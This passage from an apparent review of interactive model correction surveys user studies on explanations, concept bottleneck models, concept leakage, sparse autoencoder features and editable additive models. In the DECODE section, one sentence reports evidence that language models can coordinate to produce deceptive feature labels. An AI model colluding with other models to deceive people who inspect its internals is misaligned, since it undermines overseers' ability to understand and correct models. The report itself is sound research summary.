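| Correct the label | 27% | 62% |
| Name three words | 23% | 48% |

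People who saw the poor program's explanations and could not respond were the most frustrated, tended to trust the program least and were least willing to use it. Giving feedback helped, but explanations increased frustration by 23 to 35 percentage points whether or not people could respond, with no significant interaction between explanations and feedback. In their comments, participants complained mainly about the program's poor quality, which the odd choice of words had exposed, rather than about being unable to correct it.

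This frustration isn't necessarily a bad result, since a program that misfiles nearly a quarter of the emails may not deserve trust. A second experiment, with 180 people, used a program that was right 94.4% of the time. Participants were less frustrated overall, and neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected their frustration. But asking people to name words without showing them the program's own words lowered their trust.

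The lay participants' corrections did not affect the program during the session, but the researchers later applied the feedback from the first experiment to measure its effect on accuracy. Adding a participant's 20 corrected or confirmed labels to the training data increased accuracy by 7.1 points on average. Raising the weight of each word the participant had named by 20% for the chosen sport, and lowering it by 20% for the other, increased accuracy by 9.7 points.

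Seeing the program's words as explanations did not make participants' feedback more useful. The gain in accuracy differed by less than 0.2 points between people who saw them and people who did not. About 77% of the words that participants chose were not among the program's top three, so they mostly contributed knowledge of sport that they already had. The program mainly lacked training data, and the researchers had removed the senders' addresses so that it could not use them as a shortcut. Explanations should matter more when the fault is a shortcut that nobody would think of without an explanation.

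The study also found that 53% of people in the groups that gave no feedback expected the poor program to get right an email it had previously got wrong. Some mistakenly thought that such programs learn from their own errors. People who believe this, including doctors, may see little reason to report faults.

### Explanations during labelling

In Teso and Kersting's proposed loop, a person sees the model's answer and explanation before giving their own label, and may be influenced by them. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested for this influence with 36 online workers, 12 in each of three groups. The workers judged whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. One group saw only these details, another also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw the details, the prediction and a bar chart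 of feature scores.

Each worker labelled 20 cases for a model that had just started learning and 20 for one already trained on about 200 labels. The program retrained the model after every label, so the workers' answers changed it.

| What workers saw | Agreed with the early model | Correct labels, early model | Agreed with the later model | Correct labels, later model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 55.0% | 66.7% | 47.9% | 54.2% |
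| Prediction | 58.3% | 62.1% | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| Prediction and explanation | 62.9% | 63.3% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing explanations helped workers who had done well on 20 practice questions give more correct labels, but made those who had done badly less accurate and more likely to accept a wrong prediction. Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that people stay too close to the first answer they see. People who discussed loan decisions with a chatbot showed similar overreliance. The groups were very small, so the result needs replication. The final models were about equally accurate in all three groups.

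If the pattern holds, explanations are most useful to people who know enough to reject them, which is a reason to use domain experts. But the score on the practice questions measured skill at this task, not professional knowledge. The program also chose the cases where the model's predictions were least certain, which were hard for everyone. One of the researchers, who knew the data well, labelled only 75% correctly.

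Explanations did help workers judge the model's progress. Trust rose more from the early model to the later one among workers who saw explanations than among those who saw only the details. This could help an expert decide when to stop. Teso and Kersting suggest hiding explanations in the first rounds because an untrained model's reasons can be arbitrarily bad and confuse people. That might reduce anchoring, but it would also hide evidence that the model isn't ready.

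### Feedback that does not fit a mask

Ghai and colleagues also invited workers to comment on the explanations in their own words. They wrote 258 comments, 45% of which were too vague to use. The table shows the main kinds of useful comments and whether an annotation mask could express them.

| Comment | Number | Example | Could a mask express it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a feature's weight | 81 | Marital status should count somewhat less | No, a mask can only tell the model to ignore it |
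| Remove, reverse or add a feature | 28 | Being female should not lower the prediction | Only the removal |
| Rank features | 12 | Occupation should count more than marital status | No, though a method like HINT can use rankings |
| Combine features | 10 | Working hours matter less in farming and fishing | Partly, by masking hours for those jobs only |
| Question the overall logic | 6 | Every feature shown points to a high income, but the prediction is low | No |

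Workers most often asked for a feature to count for more or less, and some commented on the same feature in case after case, as if adjusting it towards a value they had in mind. Workers who saw only predictions wrote mostly about occupation, while those who also saw charts commented on a wider range of features, saying for example that being married carried too much weight.

In the workers' ratings of the explanations, Ghai and colleagues found signs that people are less inclined to accept an answer while faulting its reasons than to reject an answer while seeing some merit in its reasons. This suggests a problem for CAIPI, which asks for a corrected explanation only when the model's answer is right. A radiologist who agrees with a diagnosis may not look hard at the saliency map, so CAIPI could fail to collect the corrections it relies on.

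### Time and effort

None of these studies separately measured how much longer it takes to correct an explanation than to give a label, but the 2026 experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues give a rough upper limit. Sessions averaged 11 minutes for 90 photographs and 19 or 24 minutes for 45 passages of text, or about 7 seconds a photograph and 25 to 32 seconds a passage. These averages include instructions, waiting and questionnaires, and they combine people who corrected explanations with people who did not.

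Ross and colleagues' test with coloured images needed either 50 or 1,000 masks, depending on how they arranged the training. At 25 seconds each, 50 masks would take about 20 minutes and 1,000 would take about seven hours. A careful outline on an X-ray could take much longer than choosing five words, so needing fewer masks may save a radiologist a lot of time.

Giving feedback takes effort as well as time. In the study by Ghai and colleagues, workers with some knowledge of AI found labelling more demanding when they had explanations, perhaps because they examined the explanations more closely. Those who disliked effortful thinking were less satisfied with the task. A hospital that asks every doctor for corrections may therefore get careful feedback from only some of them.

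### Domain experts

Very few studies have had domain experts correct a model. The work on sugar beet relied on one judgement by one plant physiologist. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (2024) summarises the largest set of evidence, three studies with 174 healthcare experts in total. The experts worked on a model that predicts diabetes, and they changed its training data instead of marking its explanations.

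*EXMOS* (2024) reports that experts improved the model most when they saw explanations of both the training data and the model as a whole. In that group, 88.8% raised the model's accuracy. Experts said information about the data, such as its quality and distribution, helped them choose better changes. This is good evidence that healthcare experts can improve a model without writing code, but a gain in accuracy does not show that they removed a shortcut.

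Expertise does not guarantee correct feedback. For *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims in AI-written research reports on subjects they had published on. Their pay depended partly on passing hidden tests, yet they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. The researchers had chosen important and risky claims, and checking a claim is different from correcting an explanation. Still, the result is a reason for caution about simulated feedback, which treats one expert's answer as the truth.

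Experts may also disagree with each other, but none of these studies gave several doctors the same saliency map and compared their masks. Related projects often use substitutes for experts. *T-FIX* (2025) examines whether language models' explanations match expert reasoning. Machine learning PhD students checked part of its method after experts taught them what to look for. On two of the three steps, their agreement was about 0.4, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

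Averaging can hide such disagreement. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) collected ratings from online workers for explanations of 1,050 predictions about shots in football, with five raters for each. It counted an explanation as low quality if its average rating was below 3. If three people rate an explanation 2 and two rate it 5, the average is 3.2, so it counts as high quality even though most raters, perhaps wrongly, disliked it.

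The same choice arises with masks. Suppose one radiologist thinks a bright area beside the lung is irrelevant and another thinks it is a sign of disease. Masking everything that either of them rejects may remove real evidence, while masking only what both reject may leave a shortcut in place. Teso and Kersting suggest giving less weight to corrections that may be wrong, but the engineer must still judge whose corrections those are. The engineer could also train a separate model with each radiologist's mask and show both radiologists the cases on which the models disagree. The radiologists could then argue about particular patients, whose later test results might settle the question.

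## Correcting the concepts a model uses

Two radiologists may mark the same patch of a knee X-ray as irrelevant for different reasons. One thinks the model has misclassified a scanning artefact as a bone spur. The other thinks the patch does show a bone spur, but that bone spurs influence the prediction too much. An annotation mask records neither reason, although the first problem requires better detection of bone spurs and the second requires a different formula for the prediction. The radiologists can state either objection only if the model has a separate number for "bone spur".

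A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, then computes its output from those predictions. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks. They write the model as f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into concept scores and f turns the scores into a prediction. To train it, developers need images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the final answer.

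Suppose a model grades the severity of arthritis as

severity = 2 × bone spur + joint narrowing.

For one X-ray, the model predicts 0.2 for bone spur and 0.9 for joint narrowing, so the severity is 2 × 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.3. A radiologist who sees an obvious spur sets that score to 1, and the severity rises to 2.9. Researchers call such an edit an intervention. It overrides the decision for this X-ray but leaves g and f unchanged, so the next X-ray with a similar spur may get a score of 0.2 again.

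The radiologist can also set bone spur to 0 to see how much the predicted severity depends on it. Like other what-if tests, this shows how the model responds, not what would happen to the patient.

### The original experiments

Koh and colleagues tested the approach on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They compared ordinary networks with bottleneck models trained in several ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept values. In joint training, f and g learn together, so g's concept scores can be adjusted to improve f's predictions. The table shows the errors before any intervention, with knee results given as root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

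| Model | Knee X-rays | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% wrong |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% wrong |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% wrong |

The bottleneck therefore did not worsen predictions on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy somewhat on the birds. Replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values reduced the error on the X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model needed corrections to several groups of attributes before its accuracy rose much, partly because the researchers chose the groups at random.

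A program simulated the corrections by looking up the true values in the dataset, so nobody had to notice that a concept was wrong. The knee values came mostly from a single radiologist's reading, which makes them a fair stand-in for an expert's opinion. The bird values were less realistic, because the researchers gave every bird the typical attributes of its species. A correction could therefore give the model information about the species that was not in the photograph. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic.

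They also tested whether using concepts keeps a model from relying on the background of a photograph. In the training photographs, they pasted each species onto its own type of background, and in the test photographs they shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test photographs wrong, while the jointly trained bottleneck model got 48.2% wrong. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training and was harder to predict from the background. The bottleneck model's error rate was still high, so using concepts did not remove the problem.

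### Information that leaks past the named concepts

Independent training gave the best results after all the concepts were corrected, although it was slightly worse without corrections. In one jointly trained model, whose training gave little weight to concept accuracy, replacing the predicted concepts with correct values slightly increased the error. The concept scores in such a model can contain information other than the concepts they are named after.

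Suppose that calcification adds 0.6 to the true severity but is not on the list of concepts. Joint training could produce a model that gives a bone spur score of 0.3 to knees with calcification and no spur. If joint narrowing is 1, the model predicts a severity of 2 × 0.3 + 1 = 1.6, which is correct. The concept prediction also looks correct, because a score below 0.5 counts as "absent". But if a radiologist correctly sets the bone spur score to 0, the predicted severity falls to 1.0, which is less accurate.

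This is called concept leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that a leaking score no longer gives the probability that the concept is present. In the example, 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of a spur. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by the accuracy that the concepts cannot account for:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

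A model with leakage can thus look better than an honest one until somebody corrects it.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is often necessary, because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model whose list lacks "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles. Many designs therefore add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that also feed into the prediction. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds well to corrections, and gives two conditions for this:

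- **Sufficiency.** The unnamed numbers contain everything in the image that bears on the answer and is missing from the concepts.
- **Localisation.** What each named concept contributes to the answer is in its own score and not spread over the other numbers.

To encourage benign leakage, the paper proposes training the model to be accurate when every named concept has its true value.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that these conditions do not guarantee safe corrections. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, correcting a concept can increase the average error by an arbitrarily large amount. This can happen because the unnamed numbers stay fixed during an intervention. For example, suppose the bone spur detector often misses spurs on blurred X-rays,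 and the side channel compensates by adding 1.6. The knee that scored 1.3 then gets the correct total of 2.9. If a radiologist now sets bone spur to 1, the model counts the spur twice and the total rises to 4.5.

Good results after corrections do not prove that a model is free of leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) studied models that represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score, and found that some responded very well to interventions despite severe leakage. An expert's corrections can therefore improve such a model's predictions even if the expert is wrong about what information the model uses.

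### Correcting some concepts and not others

A doctor will rarely check every concept, and a partial correction can do harm even without leakage. Suppose the joint in the first knee only looks narrow because of the angle of the X-ray. The true values are 1 for bone spur and 0 for narrowing, so the true severity is 2.

| Concepts corrected | Bone spur | Joint narrowing | Severity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
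| None | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Bone spur | 1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The model's two mistakes partly cancelled out, and correcting only one of them removed that protection. Verghese and colleagues measure such effects over a whole population. If R(S) is the average error after the concepts in the set S receive their true values, the harm is

η(S) = R(S) − R(no corrections).

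A positive value means the correction does harm on average. In their experiments, corrections did more harm when the list of concepts was less complete. Training the model to be accurate when every concept is corrected reduced the harm from full corrections but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones. The researchers therefore added a penalty during training whenever a step in a sequence of corrections increased the error. Training with both objectives made partial corrections much safer without reducing accuracy.

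Experts have limited time, so it also matters which concepts they check. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) notes that the value of an intervention depends on which concepts and cases people look at. In a test with birds, *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) used a program to choose which of 28 attribute groups would be most useful to correct. Correcting ten groups achieved about 60% of the possible improvement, and correcting more than 19 added almost nothing.

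In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train a model that either predicts a value for each concept or defers to a person. Training takes into account the burden of asking a person and the mistakes that person might make. For one photograph of a sparrow, the model deferred on only five of the 112 attributes. But some of these were hard for people too, because grass covered part of the bird's underside and its back was barely visible.

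Asking experts about uncertain concepts may not improve a model's predictions, because experts can misjudge the concepts too. When Pugnana and colleagues simulated people who sometimes misjudged the birds' attributes, asking about attributes did not improve species identification. In the knee example, a radiologist who mistakes an artefact for a spur adds 1.6 to the severity, just as one who finds a real spur does.

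Letting a person make the final decision can help when the list of concepts is inadequate. In another test, the listed concepts could not distinguish deer from cats even when corrected, so it was better to let a person name the animal. Accuracy was about 83% when asking a person carried a high penalty and 98% when it carried none, with people deciding about 18% of the cases.

### Interventions by real people

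Many papers use the word "intervention" for tests without people. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, tests "human intervention" by adding a concept typical of the correct class to a written description of each image. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on the flower species the model most often got wrong. However, the program used the correct answer to choose the concept, and an expert examining a new flower would not have that answer.

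*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each participant examined ten photographs of either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model gave a diagnosis and scores for 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Participants could change each score with a slider and see whether the diagnosis changed. Half of them also saw saliency maps.

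Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders, making 93 changes, of which only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Their own diagnoses were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who did not use the sliders. With so few people, the study could have missed a substantial benefit or harm. It also had no group that worked without the model or without editable concepts.

The doctors' changes mostly maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept scores, but they did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the doctors gave the concepts different weights. If so, the doctors were correcting the scores from g when the fault lay in f, which weighs them. A doctor can discover such a fault by changing the score for an important sign and seeing that the diagnosis stays the same, but changing scores cannot repair f.

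Doctors agreed with the model's initial diagnosis in 65.6% of the cases where they used the sliders to change a score and 81.8% of the others. The model diagnosed 70% of these photographs correctly, so the researchers suggest that the sliders helped doctors trust it appropriately. However, the doctors chose when to use the sliders, and probably used them when they already doubted the diagnosis.

A much larger study with lay people, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), allows a fairer comparison. It randomly assigned 705 participants to four levels of help. In one experiment, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they distinguished two sparrow species. The model used six concepts for each task and was right about 80% of the cases. The table shows participants' accuracy.

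| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Editable concepts were hardly better than fixed ones in either task. Showing the concepts helped people avoid repeating some of the model's mistakes. When the model misjudged an email, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% of the time for those who saw only the label.

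Participants were more likely to change wrong concepts than right ones. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are a matter of opinion, they changed 22% and 9%. But about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. When these people were excluded, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than with the label only. Bogani and colleagues take this as evidence that interaction helps those who engage with it. They acknowledge that the people who edited may have been more motivated, but doubt that this fully explains the result, because excluding inactive participants made no difference for emails. Motivation could still matter more for an unfamiliar task that rewards close inspection, so the comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more reliable.

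### Storing a correction

In all these studies, each correction applied only to the case the person was reviewing. Steinmann and colleagues designed a memory so that one correction can also apply to later cases.

1. The radiologist changes bone spur from 0.2 to 1.
2. The program stores this change together with the network's internal representation of the X-ray.
3. For each new X-ray, the program looks for the most similar stored case.
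4. If the two are close enough, it applies the stored change. Otherwise, it leaves the prediction alone.

The developers choose the largest distance at which reusing corrections does not reduce accuracy on known cases. The network's weights stay the same, but the system as a whole treats future cases differently, so this corrects the model and not only a decision.

Steinmann and colleagues compared the memory with fine-tuning, which here meant training the existing model further on the cases that supplied the corrections. In the tests with digits, the model first recognised the digit and then classified it as odd or even. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers.

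| Test | Original model | With memory | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs of birds | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Digits, with few examples of "9" in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Coloured digits, with colour as a shortcut | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

Fine-tuning was much better at removing the shortcut. But an engineer can add a correction to the memory without retraining the model, and can delete it if it proves wrong. Teso and colleagues list easy reversal among the principles for systems that learn from people's feedback. Reversal matters here because one mistaken correction could affect every similar X-ray.

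All the corrections in these experiments were simulated and correct. The bird test also favoured the memory, because the stored and new cases were versions of the same photographs with changes such as blur or different colours, while two patients' X-rays will seldom be so alike.

The memory can also flag likely mistakes before anybody corrects them, by finding new cases that resemble past errors. On the coloured digits, it separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, scoring 83.4 against 65.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. This might help the program show an expert the confident mistakes that a search for uncertain predictions would miss. The memory needs some examples without the shortcut to start with.

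### Changing how a model uses concepts

The radiologist who thinks bone spurs count for too much needs a change to f. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) showed how to use feedback about concepts in training. In their model, one network turns a picture into a table of objects with their size, shape, material and colour, and a second network classifies the picture from that table. An explanation marks the table entries that influenced the classification, so a person can reject the use of an object's colour without rejecting the use of the whole object.

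In one of their tests, pictures in a certain class always contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube was always grey during training, but its colour varied in the test pictures. The feedback was a rule never to use grey for this class, which a pixel mask could not have conveyed. The researchers applied the rule by penalising attribution on the colour entries, much as the gradient penalty does for masked pixels. Accuracy on the test pictures rose from about 82% to 91%. The feedback was simulated. The pictures were computer drawings with a few simple attributes, so extracting the concepts was far easier than it would be for an X-ray.

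Other models learn their own concepts as prototypes, which are parts of training images. To classify a bird, such a model compares parts of the new photograph with its prototypes, perhaps a striped wing or a yellow beak. If a prototype is a patch of sky, anyone can see that it is irrelevant to the species.

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that lets people say which prototypes the model should forget and which it should keep. Further training then discourages prototypes that resemble the forgotten ones. One judgement can apply to many photographs, unlike a mask, which applies to only one. In an online experiment, lay people gave feedback good enough to remove misleading prototypes, making this one of the few methods tested with real corrections that changed the model. However, prototypes have no names, so if one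 shows a wing against the sky, the user may not know whether the model is matching the feathers or the sky.

### Switching off features in a language model

A language model has no list of named concepts to edit. Its internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, most of which play a part in many unrelated ideas. Researchers try to separate these ideas with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on that activity. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe its two steps as

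f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

Here x is the model's activity, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of f are called features, which here are not parts of the input. Training makes x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. In the model that Kim and colleagues studied, x has 3,584 entries and f has 16,384. Typically, fewer than 1% of the features in a sparse autoencoder are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one idea that a person can recognise from the texts that activate it.

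In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to remove a shortcut from a classifier, with a method they call SHIFT. They trained the classifier on a small language model's activity to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels could not show whether the classifier should use profession or gender. The correction had four steps.

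1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's output.
2. Read the texts that activate each feature and decide what it represents.
3. Switch off the features that are irrelevant to the profession, such as those for female pronouns.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier with those features still off.

The researchers examined 67 features and judged 55 irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. An ideal classifier would match the profession every time and the gender half the time.

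| Classifier | Output matches profession | Output matches gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Irrelevant features off | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| Irrelevant features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% |

Switching off randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the judgements. After retraining, the classifier did as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers used no biographies of female professors or male nurses to correct it. This is strong evidence that a person's judgement about a concept can remove a shortcut from a language model's classifier. But the researchers who made the judgements had also built the shortcut, and gender is unusually easy to recognise in text.

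Later results are mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data, and found no consistent advantage over simpler classifiers that use the model's activity directly. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recommend a narrower role in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A hospital that already suspects a model uses patients' gender can collect balanced data or test the model on altered records. A list of active features would be more useful for revealing a shortcut that nobody had suspected.

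### Checking what a feature means

Such a list helps only if its labels are right. With thousands of features, researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another score them, so no person may ever compare a label with the texts it describes. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive labels. Their system, DECODE, brings people back into this process. It shows the texts that activate a feature beside labels from three language models, indicates where the labels agree, and asks the user to sort features into five categories:

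- the labels describe the feature well;
- the labels miss a pattern in spelling or form;
- the labels miss the topic or context;
- the feature has no coherent meaning;
- two features divide one idea arbitrarily.

Users can easily miss an arbitrary division between features if they look at one feature at a time. In one case, a feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but another responded to "state". Each label was accurate on its own. In a correction method like SHIFT, a similar division could leave part of a shortcut in place. For example, a user might switch off a feature for female pronouns without noticing that a different feature responds to "herself".

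Three researchers with experience in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, each spent about two hours using DECODE. They labelled 138 to 168 items by hand, and software extended their judgements to all 16,384 features. In the results, 45% to 51% of the features had good labels, and 43% to 46% had no coherent meaning. Better labels would not help with the incoherent features, because the fault is in the sparse autoencoder.

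To check the researchers' work, one of the paper's authors and a language model judged the 233 features that at least one researcher had put in a final category by hand. The table shows how well each source agreed with these reference judgments, measured by macro-F1, which weights all five categories equally and has a maximum of 1.

| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
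| One researcher, including the software's extensions | 0.37–0.41 |
| One researcher, judgements by hand only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One researcher, the software's extensions only | 0.23–0.29 |
| All three researchers together | 0.62 |

People's own judgements were much better than the automatic scores, but the software extended them poorly. The combined score of 0.62 does not show that three people could sort all the features this well, because at least one of them had judged every feature in the reference set by hand. The reference set also reflects one author's view of the categories, so it is not an independent standard.

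DECODE was most useful for recognising features without a coherent meaning. Individual researchers using the software found 67% to 87% of those in the reference set. The automatic scores identified 10% and rated most of the rest as well explained. An engineer could therefore use DECODE to avoid acting on meaningless features, though its finer distinctions are less reliable. The system only diagnoses problems and does not switch features off or retrain anything.

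The order of the evidence also affected people's judgements. One researcher read the language models' labels before the texts and later had to reverse three decisions. The other two formed their own opinion from the texts first and did not have this problem. One participant also wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature responded. This would suit domain experts too. For example, a nurse who doubted that a feature meant "clinical experience" could try sentences from real biographies, changing only the pronouns.

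## Editing rules, weights and curves directly

People have to work out what a feature in a language model means before they can safely switch it off. In a simpler model, each part, such as the weight of one word, can have a plain meaning from the start. An explanation can then display the model's own parts, so editing the display also edits the model. This avoids the problem Weld and Bansal described of translating an edit to an explanation into an edit to the model.

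### Word weights in a text classifier

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. It uses a naive Bayes classifier. For each folder, the classifier multiplies the folder's share of the training messages by the probability of every word in the new message, and the folder with the larger result wins. The probability of a word is

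P(word | folder) = (p + F) / (total of p + total of F)

where F is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages and the totals run over all the words. The number p, usually 1, acts as a count of extra, imaginary occurrences. Without it, a single word that had never occurred in a folder would rule that folder out.

EluciDebug shows each word's probabilities as a pair of bars, and dragging a bar changes p. Suppose the program's vocabulary is 20 words, which together occur 100 times in each folder. "Ice" occurs three times in the hockey folder and never in the baseball folder, so its probabilities are 4/120 and 1/120, a ratio of 4 to 1 in favour of hockey. If the user raises p for hockey to 6, the hockey probability becomes 9/125 and the ratio rises to about 8.6 to 1. As the user labels more messages, F grows and would weaken this edit, so EluciDebug rescales p to preserve the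 edit's influence. Users can also add or remove words and undo any change.

The researchers tested EluciDebug with 77 lay people who had little or no programming experience. The program started with ten labelled messages about hockey or baseball and 1,185 unlabelled ones, and participants had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. Of these participants, 37 could only label messages, while the other 40 also saw explanations and could edit words. Feedback from both groups changed the model itself. The table gives group averages, with accuracy measured as an F1 score (maximum 1).

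| Measure | Labels only | Labels, explanations and word edits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| F1 score of the classifier used in the session | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 score of a classifier using every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

The word edits helped during the session, but the comparison favoured them because the program limited the labels-only group to ten automatically chosen words, while the other group ended with about 36. When the researchers later removed this limit, the labels-only group got the best result. That later analysis ignored the word edits, so it mainly compares the labels-only group's 182 labels with the other group's 47. Editing words seems most useful when examples are scarce, for instance when a user wants a folder for a new project.

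The difference in understanding is also less impressive than it looks, because participants who had used the explanations could see a list of word weights during the test. The test asked which folder the classifier would choose for short messages, and why. Most of that group's advantage came from words with no obvious link to the subject, which they could look up. Few people in either group realised that folder size also affects the prediction. Someone who doesn't know this may keep adjusting words when the real problem is that one folder has too many training messages.

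### Curves that doctors can redraw

A weight works well for a word, but a doctor may expect risk to rise with both very low and very high body temperature. A generalised additive model can represent this because it has a separate curve for each feature. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, write it as

g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

where β₀ is a constant and each f is the curve for one feature. For yes-or-no questions, g turns the probability p of "yes" into log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The model that Kruschel and colleagues used for bike rentals was of this kind. Like the coloured sliders of Feature Space Navigator, a curve shows where the output rises and where it falls.

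Editing a curve can also reverse an effect, whereas an annotation mask can only push it towards zero. Suppose the pneumonia model starts from −2 and adds 0.5 for a patient's age and −0.4 for asthma. The total of −1.9 corresponds to a 13% risk of death. Setting the asthma term to 0 removes its effect and raises the risk to 18%, while setting it to 0.3 reverses the effect and raises the risk to 23%.

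GAM Changer is the software for such edits. An early description, *GAM Changer* (2021), notes that users can edit each curve independently because the terms add up. The arithmetic allows this, but related features can share an effect. If most patients with asthma use an inhaler, training might give −0.2 to asthma and −0.2 to the inhaler, and flattening the asthma curve would leave half the fault in place. GAM Changer lists the features most closely associated with the patients an edit affects, which could help a doctor notice the inhaler.

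Wang and colleagues describe how two doctors on the research team used the software to correct two models. One model predicted whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the other predicted deaths from pneumonia. The table shows some of the edits.

| Model | Fault in the curve | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Risk peaks at a temperature of 96°F | Draw a straight line from 95°F to 96.5°F | 96°F is not more dangerous than 95°F |
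| Sepsis | Risk dips between 103°F and 104°F | Flatten the dip | Doctors may delay treatment while they see whether a drug lowers the fever |
| Pneumonia | Risk drops sharply after age 100 | Give these patients the same risk as slightly younger ones | The evidence is too weak to justify less care |
| Pneumonia | Asthma lowers the risk | Remove the effect of asthma | Patients with asthma probably received earlier and better care |

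Some of these choices required medical knowledge. In the sepsis model, risk fluctuated as children's breathing rate rose above normal. The team could have replaced this part of the curve with a straight line, but the doctor preferred a tool that makes the curve rise while changing it as little as possible. A straight line would have removed a plateau at moderately fast breathing rates. These rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

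Other edits reflected which kind of error the doctor considered worse. Very low blood pressure readings were rare and often wrong, but the doctor still raised the risk score for them because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that this preference might be reversed in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

These cases show that doctors can state detailed corrections and that the corrections take effect immediately, but not that patients would be better off. The doctors helped design the software, and a machine learning researcher operated it in the pneumonia session. The team planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for use in a large hospital but did not report a test on new patients.

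The software's accuracy figures cannot show whether an edit improves the model, because they came from a sample of the training data. The edit for patients over 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004 and turned two correct predictions into false alarms among the 28 patients affected. As with the newsgroup classifier, old data can also make a good correction look harmful, because the patients with asthma in that data did survive more often.

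### Disagreement about the right curve

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists who built additive models at work to try GAM Changer on a model of loan repayment. All seven gave it the highest rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about what to correct. In one curve, applicants with no debt scored lower than those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, because people without debts may have little experience of repaying them.

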